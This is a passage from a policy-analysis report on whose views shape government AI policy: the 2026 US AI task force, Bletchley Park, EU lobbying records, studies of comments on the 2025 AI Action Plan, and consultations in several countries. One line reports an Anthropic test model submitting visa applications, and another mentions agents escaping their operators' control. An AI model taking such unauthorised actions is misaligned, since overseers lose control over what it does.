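- Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among the wider membership. The task force must produce a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

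Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* described the task force as a single point of coordination for the government's contacts with all of them. If officials do consult all these groups, they will hear from a wider range of people than Biden did in San Francisco.

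Kupor's early plans were narrower. He told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that he intended to begin by seeking views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that he expected the task force to stay in close touch with AI companies. He also said that officials had to take people's "anxieties and the concerns seriously". All four industries use AI or worry about attacks that involve it, so they may well disagree with AI developers. A bank, for example, might want developers to accept liability for an agent that breaks into its systems. But businesses that buy AI are unlikely to speak for tenants, children or the workers it might replace.

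The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started the 120-day period, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
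- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability".

The first two are security subjects. The third could cover almost anything, from agents that escape their operators' control to companies that refuse to compensate their victims. Discrimination, privacy, jobs and children's safety have no category of their own, although Ferguson's agency deals with some of them. The choice of author also matters because Zuckerberg and Huang sit on the council, their companies signed the accord, and the task force has to oversee how the signatories carry it out.

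This route has one advantage for critics. The council comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so it usually has to meet in public, and the president must respond to any report it publishes. The Act doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so these requirements may not apply to the task force.

According to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), officials did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. But after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the four leaders publicly warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or "a failure to take responsibility". Michael's job is to build a system for companies to report such problems.

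### Whether the task force has heard from critics

Published accounts of the task force's work up to early December 2026 name no industry critic who has met with it. The clearest record of outside participation is of a meeting on 3 December between officials and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton, Michael, Kupor, Ferguson and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended.

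The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The White House statement, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentioned no other outside participants. It presented some conclusions as shared by officials and companies, who together "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. A critic might have asked who would choose the auditors and whether the public would see their findings.

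Companies may also have an advantage in future contact with the task force. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, an article on a small technology news site, that the task force would communicate with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This would be convenient for everyone involved, but it would also give the industry a permanent channel to the task force, and no equivalent has been announced for critics.

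Nobody outside the government can currently confirm that the task force has kept Trump's promise to consult public interest groups. Officials may have met consumer or religious groups privately, and they still have about two months to hold such meetings. The task force could also be reading critics' letters and articles.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, suggested giving such groups a formal role. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expected the six companies to set up an organisation to regulate themselves, and argued that nobody would trust them to define safety alone. Under his proposal, civil society would nominate an organisation to report the harms it considered most serious. Public interest groups could also join the companies' new body as members. If that body rejected their advice, they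 could say so publicly or take the matter to an official the task force had chosen. This would leave a record of which requests failed, which the San Francisco meeting lacks.

The evidence so far fits the prediction that critics lose access as governments talk more about security. In the summer of 2023 the White House arranged two meetings with critics and civil society, and in late 2026 an intelligence chief met six companies. But the change of president alone could explain this. Trump's first AI committee also met in private in 2018, when his administration talked mainly about American industry.

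### Britain's published meetings and the Bletchley guest list

British ministers disclose their meetings more regularly than American officials do. Every quarter, each department publishes a list with the minister's name, the date, the outside organisation and the purpose. Anyone can count the technology secretary's meetings with AI companies, other businesses, universities, unions and campaign groups, and see whether each group's share changes after an election or a new strategy.

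The lists often give a meeting's purpose so briefly that a reader can't tell whether a meeting with Google was about AI safety, data centres or tax. Departments publish them months after the meetings, when a decision may already be final. Most civil servants don't have to disclose their meetings at all. Britain's register of lobbyists doesn't fill these gaps, because it covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff.

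Two days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised its guest list in an open letter to Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, organised the letter. The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that small businesses and artists had also lost out. They also objected that the agenda concentrated on speculative disasters from frontier models while people were already losing jobs or facing unfair decisions by algorithms.

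The government answered that civil society would be well represented, and its published list partly supports this. The list named about 40 companies and industry bodies and about 45 universities, research institutes and civil society organisations. The second group included the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, all critical of the industry. But it also included many universities and several organisations that shared the summit's concern with catastrophic risk, and the list included no trade union.

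The government could fairly say that non-industry organisations slightly outnumbered companies, and the letter's signatories could fairly say that almost nobody there represented workers. The list also doesn't show how much influence each guest had. On the second day Sunak held a smaller session at which governments and leading AI companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. Organisations that took part only on the first day had much less chance to affect that plan.

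### The European Commission's register

The European Commission, the EU's executive, probably provides the best data for counting meetings with interest groups. Since late 2014, commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and other such groups. In 2025 the Commission extended this duty to other managers, who do more of the detailed work on policy. Each entry links to a register where organisations list their type, their lobbying budget and the laws they are interested in.

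In *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials had held by the autumn of that year, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them (about 87%), civil society in 12, and universities or research institutes in one.

The group has a clear position on lobbying, but it worked from public entries that others can check. Interpreting the figures is harder because far more companies than campaign groups have staff in Brussels, so industry would have most of the meetings even if officials accepted every request. A count of meetings also gives a courtesy call the same weight as a detailed negotiation.

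The table puts these records side by side. It leaves out public officials.

| Record | Unit | Companies and industry bodies | Universities, research bodies and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, May 2023 | Guests | 4 | 0 |
| San Francisco, June 2023 | Guests | 0 | 8 |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Organisations | About 40 | About 45 |
| European Commission meetings on AI, 2023 | Meetings | 84 | 13 |
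| Homeland Security board, April 2024 | Members | 13 | 6 |
| Super Intelligence Force, December 2026 | Organisations | 6 | 0 |

Governments tend to meet the most balanced mix of people at events they publicise and the least balanced in routine meetings. Officials chose the guests for the San Francisco meeting and the Bletchley summit, both prominent events, with an audience in mind. The Commission's figures cover ordinary working meetings, which many participants had probably requested themselves. A researcher who studied only summits and presidential visits would overestimate how much of officials' time critics get.

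### Why access and influence differ

Companies with frequent access to officials in Brussels did not get everything they wanted. Several of the largest had argued against placing duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the final AI Act included them. Critics who are invited to advise can also fail to get what they want. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 members of the expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the Commission in 2019. He had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He later wrote that after pressure from other members, including industry representatives, the final text described these only as "critical concerns".

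Companies also have an advantage over critics when a government wants a voluntary agreement, because it needs the companies' consent and each can refuse a term it dislikes. The seven companies had that power in July 2023, and the six had it again in December 2026. Tristan Harris and Steyer could offer Biden arguments and perhaps public praise, but he didn't need their signatures, and more invitations would not change this. Critics would be in a stronger position if the government were writing a binding rule, because the companies could no longer simply refuse, and officials would have to answer the critics' significant comments in public.

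## Studies of comments sent to US agencies, and how far the 2025 AI Action Plan matched them

Written comments record what each group asked a government to do, which guest lists and ministers' diaries rarely show. Researchers can therefore compare those requests with the policy that followed. The request for information (RFI) for Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, open from 6 February to 15 March 2025, produced one of the largest American collections of comments on AI.

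### What officials asked

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sought comments through the National Science Foundation, which published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Each person or organisation could respond once, in no more than 15 pages. Officials suggested about 20 topics, including chips, energy, privacy, intellectual property, safety standards and export controls. They didn't list discrimination or civil rights, though people could write about any aspect of AI policy.

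Officials had already decided some of the AI Action Plan's goals when they asked for comments. They wrote that the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. They promised to consider comments but not to reply to them. Respondents had to let the government reuse their text "without attribution", so officials did not have to show where the plan's ideas came from.

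The White House published 10,068 responses on 24 April, after NITRD, the federal office that collected them, had removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. The law firm Mintz (2025) had reported a total of 8,755 in March, but that count was evidently incomplete. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the large number of comments showed "the critical importance" of the plan, according to the White House. But most of the people who wrote in were unhappy about AI.

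### How the public's view changes with the unit counted

Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The other 755 came from companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations. IFP judged more than 90% of the individuals' responses to be very short, negative and without policy substance. About 95% were about AI and copyright, and many of those dealt with the effects on artists. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas.

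The balance between individuals and organisations depends on which responses a researcher counts.

| What is counted | Individuals | Organisations | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every published response | 9,313 | 755 | 92.5% |
| Only substantive responses, by IFP's estimates | At most about 931 | 721 | At most about 56% |
| One response per organisation, leaving out individuals | 0 | 755 | 0% |

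The comments support different conclusions about what Americans want, depending on how they are counted. If every response counts equally, the main concern was copyright. About 8,850 responses (95% of 9,313) raised it, which is 88% of all responses before adding any from organisations. If only organisations count, copyright is one subject among many. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from their 721 submissions and found that the most popular topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and "data & IP". Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations (24%), evidence about AI's risks for 605 (13%) and export controls for 194 (4%).

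None of these counts measures public opinion, because the respondents chose themselves. Counting one response per organisation gives a small start-up the same weight as Google, while weighting responses by length would favour whoever wrote the most. Meyers (2025), in *Listening at Scale*, put the collection at 4.5 million words, or about 450 per response. The longest response ran to more than 40,000 words, so it can't have kept to the 15-page limit, and it would count for as much as about 90 average ones.

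Researchers also disagree about what makes a comment substantive. IFP's estimate implies that at least 8,380 individual responses lacked substance. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) discarded only 485 of the 10,068 responses, including a one-line request for data centres in Utah. It kept several hundred that condemned AI without proposing detailed policy. An artist who wrote only that companies had stolen her work could therefore be counted in one analysis but not in another.

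### What individuals, companies and civil society wanted

Four analyses of the responses used different methods. IFP used AI software to extract each organisation's recommendations, grouped them into 20 topics and compared ten types of organisation. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to label every response with the type of sender and up to two of six outlooks. For example, "accelerationists" want rapid development and few rules, while supporters of "public interest AI" put rights and public welfare first. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo chose the same type of sender about 99% of the time and the same outlook 85% of the time. Because two models can make the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence that the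 labels are accurate than a check against human readers would have been.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) compared the 755 responses from organisations with the finished plan. Its analysts used words such as "many" and "numerous" to describe trends and gave few counts, so readers cannot check how common a request had to be to count as a trend. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare the topics raised by individuals, academics and the private sector with those in the plan.

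Despite these differences, the analyses describe the individuals who responded in much the same way. Karakanta and colleagues found that individuals wrote about AI's effects on life, while other groups were more interested in how AI is developed. The most common complaint was that companies had trained models on creative work without permission. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 responses in which people expressed deep distrust of AI, often calling it theft and predicting lost jobs or environmental damage. Some wanted further development to stop.

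Companies mostly asked for American leadership, more data centres and electricity, and a single set of national rules. IFP found that developers of frontier models tended to avoid discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Companies disagreed about regulation. Microsoft and IBM thought voluntary standards would help people trust AI, while venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz opposed most new obligations on developers. Anthropic said the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

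Civil society groups asked for accountability. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wrote about wrongful arrests and refused loans, and asked for regular bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for public comment before agencies bought AI tools. Some groups may have asked for less than they wanted because of who was in power. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, urged the government to keep developing "voluntary" standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

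In the charts by Carvão and colleagues, "civil society" covers 9,318 of the 9,583 responses they kept, because it includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, such as PepsiCo. The charts therefore mostly describe individuals' views. The close reading of the 45 submissions is a better guide to what organised critics wanted.

### The plan beside the requests

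The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. Just Security, a law and policy website, had summarised what many of the best-known organisations asked for. The table combines that summary with findings from IAPP and from Carvão and colleagues.

| Topic | Common requests from AI companies and their allies | Common requests from individuals and critics | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Freedom to train models on protected works | Permission or payment for creators | No mention |
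| State laws | A national standard that overrides them | Room for states to experiment | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules |
| Energy | Faster permits and much more power | Some objections to environmental harm | Faster permits, a stronger grid and looser environmental rules |
| Jobs | Training, and visas for skilled workers | Protection against being replaced | AI education, and retraining for displaced workers |
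| Safety testing | Voluntary standards, though Anthropic wanted some compulsory tests | Checks for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities | Evaluation of frontier models for security risks, but no new safeguards for high-risk uses |

Companies got closest to what they wanted on energy. Anthropic had asked for an extra 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had proposed special zones where data centres would be partially exempt from environmental review. Lai reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (2025) that the administration recommended changing the permit process and environmental standards to speed up construction. Trump also signed an order on data centre permits to accompany the plan. IAPP thought the plan went further on permits than commenters had suggested, but IFP found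 comments that recommended narrowing and shortening environmental reviews, so some organisations had asked for very similar changes.

Companies got only part of what they wanted on state laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI had asked for federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. The White House couldn't do this through a plan, and earlier in July the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Construction Dive reported. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instead proposed withholding AI-related funding from states with burdensome rules. It added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", wording that left much room for argument about which laws qualified.

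IAPP listed the funding proposal among the administration's new ideas, while Carvão and colleagues found that pre-emption was one of the industry's main requests. Both descriptions are reasonable, because companies had asked for pre-emption but the idea of using funding to achieve it seems to have come from the administration. A researcher would record a match here if they coded requests by goal, but might not if they coded them by the exact measure.

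Copyright, the subject of most individual comments, does not appear in the plan. This also disappointed OpenAI to some extent, because it had called its right to train on copyrighted material a "matter of national security" and wanted official support. But when Trump launched the plan, he argued that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The omission probably hurt artists more than developers, who had already trained models on large amounts of creative work and could continue unless a court or Congress stopped them.

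Two documents can discuss the same topic, such as employment, without agreeing on it. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the plan directed the Labor Department to use available money to rapidly retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. An illustrator who wanted the government to stop companies from copying her work would hardly consider that what she had asked for. Karakanta and colleagues concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. However, their method compares topics, and people who want opposite things can use many of the same words.

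The plan also left out a national privacy law and safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, which a broad range of organisations wanted. IAPP found frequent calls for both, and even some commenters who favoured faster development accepted the need for safeguards. The White House gave high priority to removing what it called ideological bias from AI, which only a few organisations had raised.

### Why a match does not prove influence

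CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that had submitted its own recommendations, wrote that the plan "reflects and incorporates many of the policy recommendations" from respondents. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence that respondents influenced the plan. Organisations alone made 4,784 recommendations, many of which contradicted one another, so almost any plan would have matched a large number of them.

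Before anyone commented, Trump's order of January 2025 had also shown companies which arguments the administration would welcome. OpenAI's warning that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could slow progress was close to what the president had already said. The companies' comments may therefore resemble the plan partly because the administration influenced the companies.

A close match between a company's proposal and later policy can mislead researchers about the company's influence. OpenAI proposed that AI companies should have a single "front door" to the federal government, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed the institute and described it as the industry's main point of contact. But Biden had already made the institute the main contact for testing in October 2024, so OpenAI may have helped to save the arrangement but did not invent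 it.

Requests missing from the plan are also hard to interpret. Officials may have read thousands of comments on copyright and decided against acting, or they may have read very few. Some suggestions could also appear in the government's updated strategy for AI research, because NITRD said it would consider the same responses when updating it. NITRD's separate call for comments on that strategy produced only 333 relevant responses.

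A fairer test of influence, which none of the four analyses ran, would start with specific, unusual proposals that officials had not made before February 2025. Researchers would record who proposed each one, check whether it appeared in the plan, and look for earlier drafts or meetings that might explain its inclusion. They would also need to compare success rates across groups, because a few adopted ideas from companies would be little evidence of greater influence if critics' unusual ideas were adopted just as often.

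The plan also called for another request for information, this time about federal regulations that hinder AI innovation and adoption. Critics could respond too, but anyone who wanted a new protection would have to argue against the premise of the question.

### Who supports their comments with evidence

Even when influence is hard to detect, researchers can measure what commenters offer officials. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran and colleagues did this for many agencies. They wanted to know whether businesses give regulators more evidence than other groups do, as the theory of information capture might suggest.

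Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for eight terms related to AI and reviewed the 208 results by hand. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. They kept only dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. This left 40 dockets from 10 agencies, with 13,698 comments in total.

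They then removed four-fifths of the comments, leaving 2,664. The largest group they excluded was 10,452 comments under two pages long. Individuals had written 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. They also excluded near-identical letters from organised campaigns and files without readable text, and ignored supplementary attachments.

The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find each sentence in these comments that cited a source, along with the source itself. The model had separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Four researchers first tested how well they agreed on where the citations were in six comments (kappa of 0.71), then marked up another 101 documents by hand to check the model. About 82% of the citing sentences the model returned were correct, and it found about 90% of those the researchers had marked. This seems accurate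 enough for comparing large groups, provided the errors were not much more common for one kind of commenter.

The researchers sorted 26,540 citations into four types: websites (54%), research articles (20%), government documents (19%) and legal sources (6%). They also sorted the commenters into six types, and used an AI tool to assign official industry codes to organisations. The tool was 84% accurate in a test of 100. They kept only the codes it assigned with higher confidence and classified 54 organisations by hand.

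Long comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers needed to compare commenters at equal length. They used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts that vary widely. Leaving out its adjustments for repeat commenters and for differences between dockets, the model is:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + effect of commenter type + 1.261 × (log word count − average log word count)

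Businesses are the baseline, with an effect of zero, so a business comment of typical length would have e^1.389, or about 4.0, citations. The effect for civil society organisations is 0.842, so a comment of the same length from one of them would have e^0.842, or 2.32, times as many. The last column below gives the result of the same calculation for every group.

| Commenter | Effect | Citations compared with business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
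|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 0.876 | 2.40 times | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 0.842 | 2.32 times | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 0.767 | 2.15 times | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 0.510 | 1.67 times | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 0 | 1 | Baseline | 4.0 |
| Individuals | −0.479 | 0.62 times | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |

The first four groups did not differ reliably from one another, so universities' small lead over civil society may be due to chance. The gap between these groups and businesses is much more reliable. Universities' advantage over businesses came mostly from research articles, which they cited roughly eight times as often. Civil society organisations cited every type of source more often than businesses did.

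Trade associations make the result for businesses less clear. They cited laws and government documents more often than individual companies did, but cited research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may write about their own experience and leave the legal case to their associations. A study that counted companies and their associations as one group would probably find a smaller gap between industry and its critics.

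### Self-citation and preprints

A comment that cites many sources may still give officials a narrow range of evidence, because organisations can cite themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% did so at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in whether they cited themselves.

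They also looked at preprints, which are research papers released before other experts have formally reviewed them. Preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, and the share did not differ reliably between groups. A journal or conference later published 43.5% of the cited preprints, and that figure should rise because many were recent. Heavy use of preprints is normal in AI research, where a new model can come out before formal review of a paper is finished, but it means that officials often receive findings that no independent expert has checked.

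In an exploratory analysis, 64.1% of the research papers that businesses cited from their own staff were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. This could be a warning sign, but the business figure is based on only 117 self-citations. Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer most often to their own research, which doesn't fit their own figures. Businesses' own papers made up 15.6% of the research they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities.

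Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers, Roger Pielke's term for advisers who widen the choices open to decision-makers. The data don't really support this, because the researchers did not record what each comment recommended. A campaign group could cite 50 varied sources in favour of one policy. The researchers acknowledge that a group's citations show only its capacity to broaden the evidence that regulators see.

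### What the short comments would have added

Removing short comments makes sense in a study of citations, since a single paragraph rarely contains any. But it limits the findings about individuals, because the figure of 0.62 applies only to people who wrote at least two pages, and they probably differ a good deal from the thousands who wrote less.

Responses to the AI Action Plan probably make up most of the excluded material. Tran and colleagues downloaded comments from NITRD's website, and the 10,068 responses published there would account for 73% of their original 13,698. Most people who complained about copyright would then have been excluded before the analysis began. The researchers justify leaving out mass campaigns partly by citing earlier work that found these campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules. That finding is a reason to exclude them from a study of influence,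 but it would be circular to conclude from the remaining comments that the public had little to say.

Short comments can also contain evidence without citing anything. Imbue, an AI company, analysed individuals' comments to another US agency on AI accountability. Its researchers found them less formal and less focused on remedies than organisations' comments, but valued them for views that would be hard to collect otherwise. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and the other from a small-business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both said they had made a decent living until recently and blamed AI systems trained on their work. An official couldn't verify either story from the letter, and the shared wording shows that somebody organised the campaign. But many such letters would be a good reason to investigate incomes in these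 industries.

### What the result means for information capture

Tran and colleagues conclude that their findings give little support to the idea that businesses capture regulators through public comments alone. That is a fair reading of the citations, but Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture is about the total amount of material officials must handle. The regression compares comments of equal length, which removes any advantage businesses gain by writing more. Doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a typical university comment by writing one twice as long. Businesses also submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

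Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information, because a developer can describe how its safety tests work, or estimate what a rule would cost, without citing anything. Tran and colleagues point out that companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press. The study does not measure how officials used the evidence, because many of the dockets never led to a regulation.

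The two studies give some reason to doubt that citing more evidence makes a comment more influential in a request for information. Universities and civil society groups cited far more evidence at equal length, yet Karakanta and colleagues found that the Action Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. This is weak evidence, because the studies cover different sets of comments and measure different things. If companies did have more influence on the plan, it probably came from something other than citations, such as shared goals, private meetings or technical knowledge that only they had.

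## Consultations traced from responses to policy in five countries

Trump's AI Action Plan resembled what companies had asked for, but nobody could show that their comments had shaped it. Better evidence comes from following a consultation from start to finish, to see what officials wanted beforehand, what people told them, what they decided and why. A government is responsive if it changes a policy because of what people said. Australia, the United States, Colombia, Britain and Canada have run AI consultations that outsiders can follow at least part of the way. The results are easier to judge when compared with what consultations usually achieve.

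### How often comments change American rules

Most research on this question concerns notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States, where agencies have to answer significant comments. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had more influence than anyone else. But a 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, which covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. Tran and colleagues, who review this research, describe related work that similarly found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, but that well-resourced groups, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence.

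In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This doesn't prove that such comments succeed, because regulators may like to think of themselves as open to evidence. One possible reason mass letter campaigns have so little effect is that campaigners often want an agency to abandon a rule, while agencies that have published a proposal are more willing to make small changes to it than to drop it.

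In Love's study of federal rules, about two-thirds of citations to comments came with no change to the text. The remaining third doesn't measure how often comments change rules, because an agency may never cite many of the comments it receives, and it may change a passage for another reason and then cite a comment that happens to support the change. Love also found that agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, which can best afford to sue.

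Even where the law requires governments to answer comments, most comments probably change nothing. None of the five AI consultations was a rulemaking with this requirement, which is a reason to expect that comments had even less effect on them.

### Three consultations from 2023 and 2024

Aaronson and Moreno asked how the governments of Australia, the United States and Colombia each reached people for consultations, who responded, and what officials did with the responses.

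| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models with openly released weights | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable use of AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% | 25% (whole private sector) |
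| Universities and research bodies | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Civil society groups | 14% | 5% | 4% |
| Government's next document | 17 January 2024 | July 2024 | 12 February 2024 |

Australia made the greatest effort to reach people. Besides holding its town hall and roundtables, the government published a discussion paper with links to background reading. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to respond.

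In the United States, Biden's 2023 order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to seek views on open models. The NTIA's head announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks, and the agency published a notice with nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the agency had tried to reach people in other ways, and thought most respondents already had a stake in the debate over open models.

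Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the comment period began, but did not include it in the call for comments. The ministry posted the call on social media only five days before the deadline. One respondent had trouble finding the document.

Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on the IAP2 participation scale, adding two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve". They concluded that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive. The added steps make the ratings of the United States and Colombia a little generous, because IAP2's "consult" level already includes a promise to explain how feedback influenced the decision. Aaronson and Moreno found no such explanation from either government, while Australia gave one for some submissions.

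### Whether the three governments ignored what they heard

Aaronson and Moreno also criticise the governments because less than 1% of each population responded. The figure is correct, but 1% is an unrealistic standard, since more than 260,000 Australians would have to respond to meet it. The differences between the countries are more informative. Australia received about 19 submissions per million people, compared with about one per million in the United States and Colombia.

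The finding that officials weren't responsive is most convincing for Colombia. The ministry issued its final roadmap six days after comments closed. It wrote in the roadmap that citizens' proposals had improved the document, and later told the researchers by email that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and added relevant contributions. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not mark any changes. It could have read the 73 forms in six days, but it could hardly have reconsidered a national plan in that time. The ministry had also consulted academics and business leaders before it asked the public, so it had probably already made the main choices.

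The American case is harder to judge. In July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. Many commenters had favoured openness, and anonymous individuals had supported it strongly. Aaronson and Moreno object that the NTIA did not show how the comments had influenced its report. Their complaint is fair, but the comments may still have influenced it.

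The match between the comments and the NTIA's advice doesn't show that the comments influenced it. The agency had not published a draft position, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind. Meta, which releases its own models openly, wanted much the same result as many of the individual commenters.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the Australian government did not change its policy, though they accept that feedback influenced the creation of a temporary expert group. Their conclusion seems too harsh. In January 2024 the government published an interim response that connected public concerns to particular measures and replied to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. It also appointed the expert group to help design safeguards, called guardrails, and promised to explore a permanent advisory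 body. However, appointing experts is easy and can postpone a decision, so in early 2024 it was reasonable to wait for firmer action.

### Australia's guardrails, proposed and dropped

On 5 September 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers and organisations using AI would have had to test their systems, keep records, allow human oversight, tell people when AI affected them and give them a way to challenge the result. The government gave the public four weeks to comment, partly on whether to put these duties into existing laws or write a new AI act.

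The 2023 comments therefore contributed to a detailed proposal for binding rules. They were not its only source, since the European Union had adopted its AI Act, with similar duties for high-risk systems, a few months earlier.

Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025.

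Whether Australia's government appears responsive depends on when a study ends. It looked responsive in September 2024, but 15 months later it had dropped the guardrails, the most important measure it had offered. The reversal is roughly what one would expect if economic framing weakens protection against harm. However, the guardrails had never become law, and the change of minister could explain their loss just as well.

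### Britain asks about copyright with an answer in mind

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It is unusually easy to trace because the government announced beforehand which option it preferred. It offered four, numbered from 0 to 3:

- Option 0 left the law as it was.
- Option 1 strengthened copyright so that AI developers would need a licence in all cases.
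- Option 2 created a broad exception for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which would have let developers train models on copyrighted works without permission.
- Option 3, the government's choice, created a similar exception but let creators and other rights holders opt out, and required more transparency from developers.

The consultation drew 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and 1,410 by email, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most came from the creative industries, including many individual artists and performers. Many respondents copied or adapted campaigners' template letters. Officials counted these as separate responses and say they read every one.

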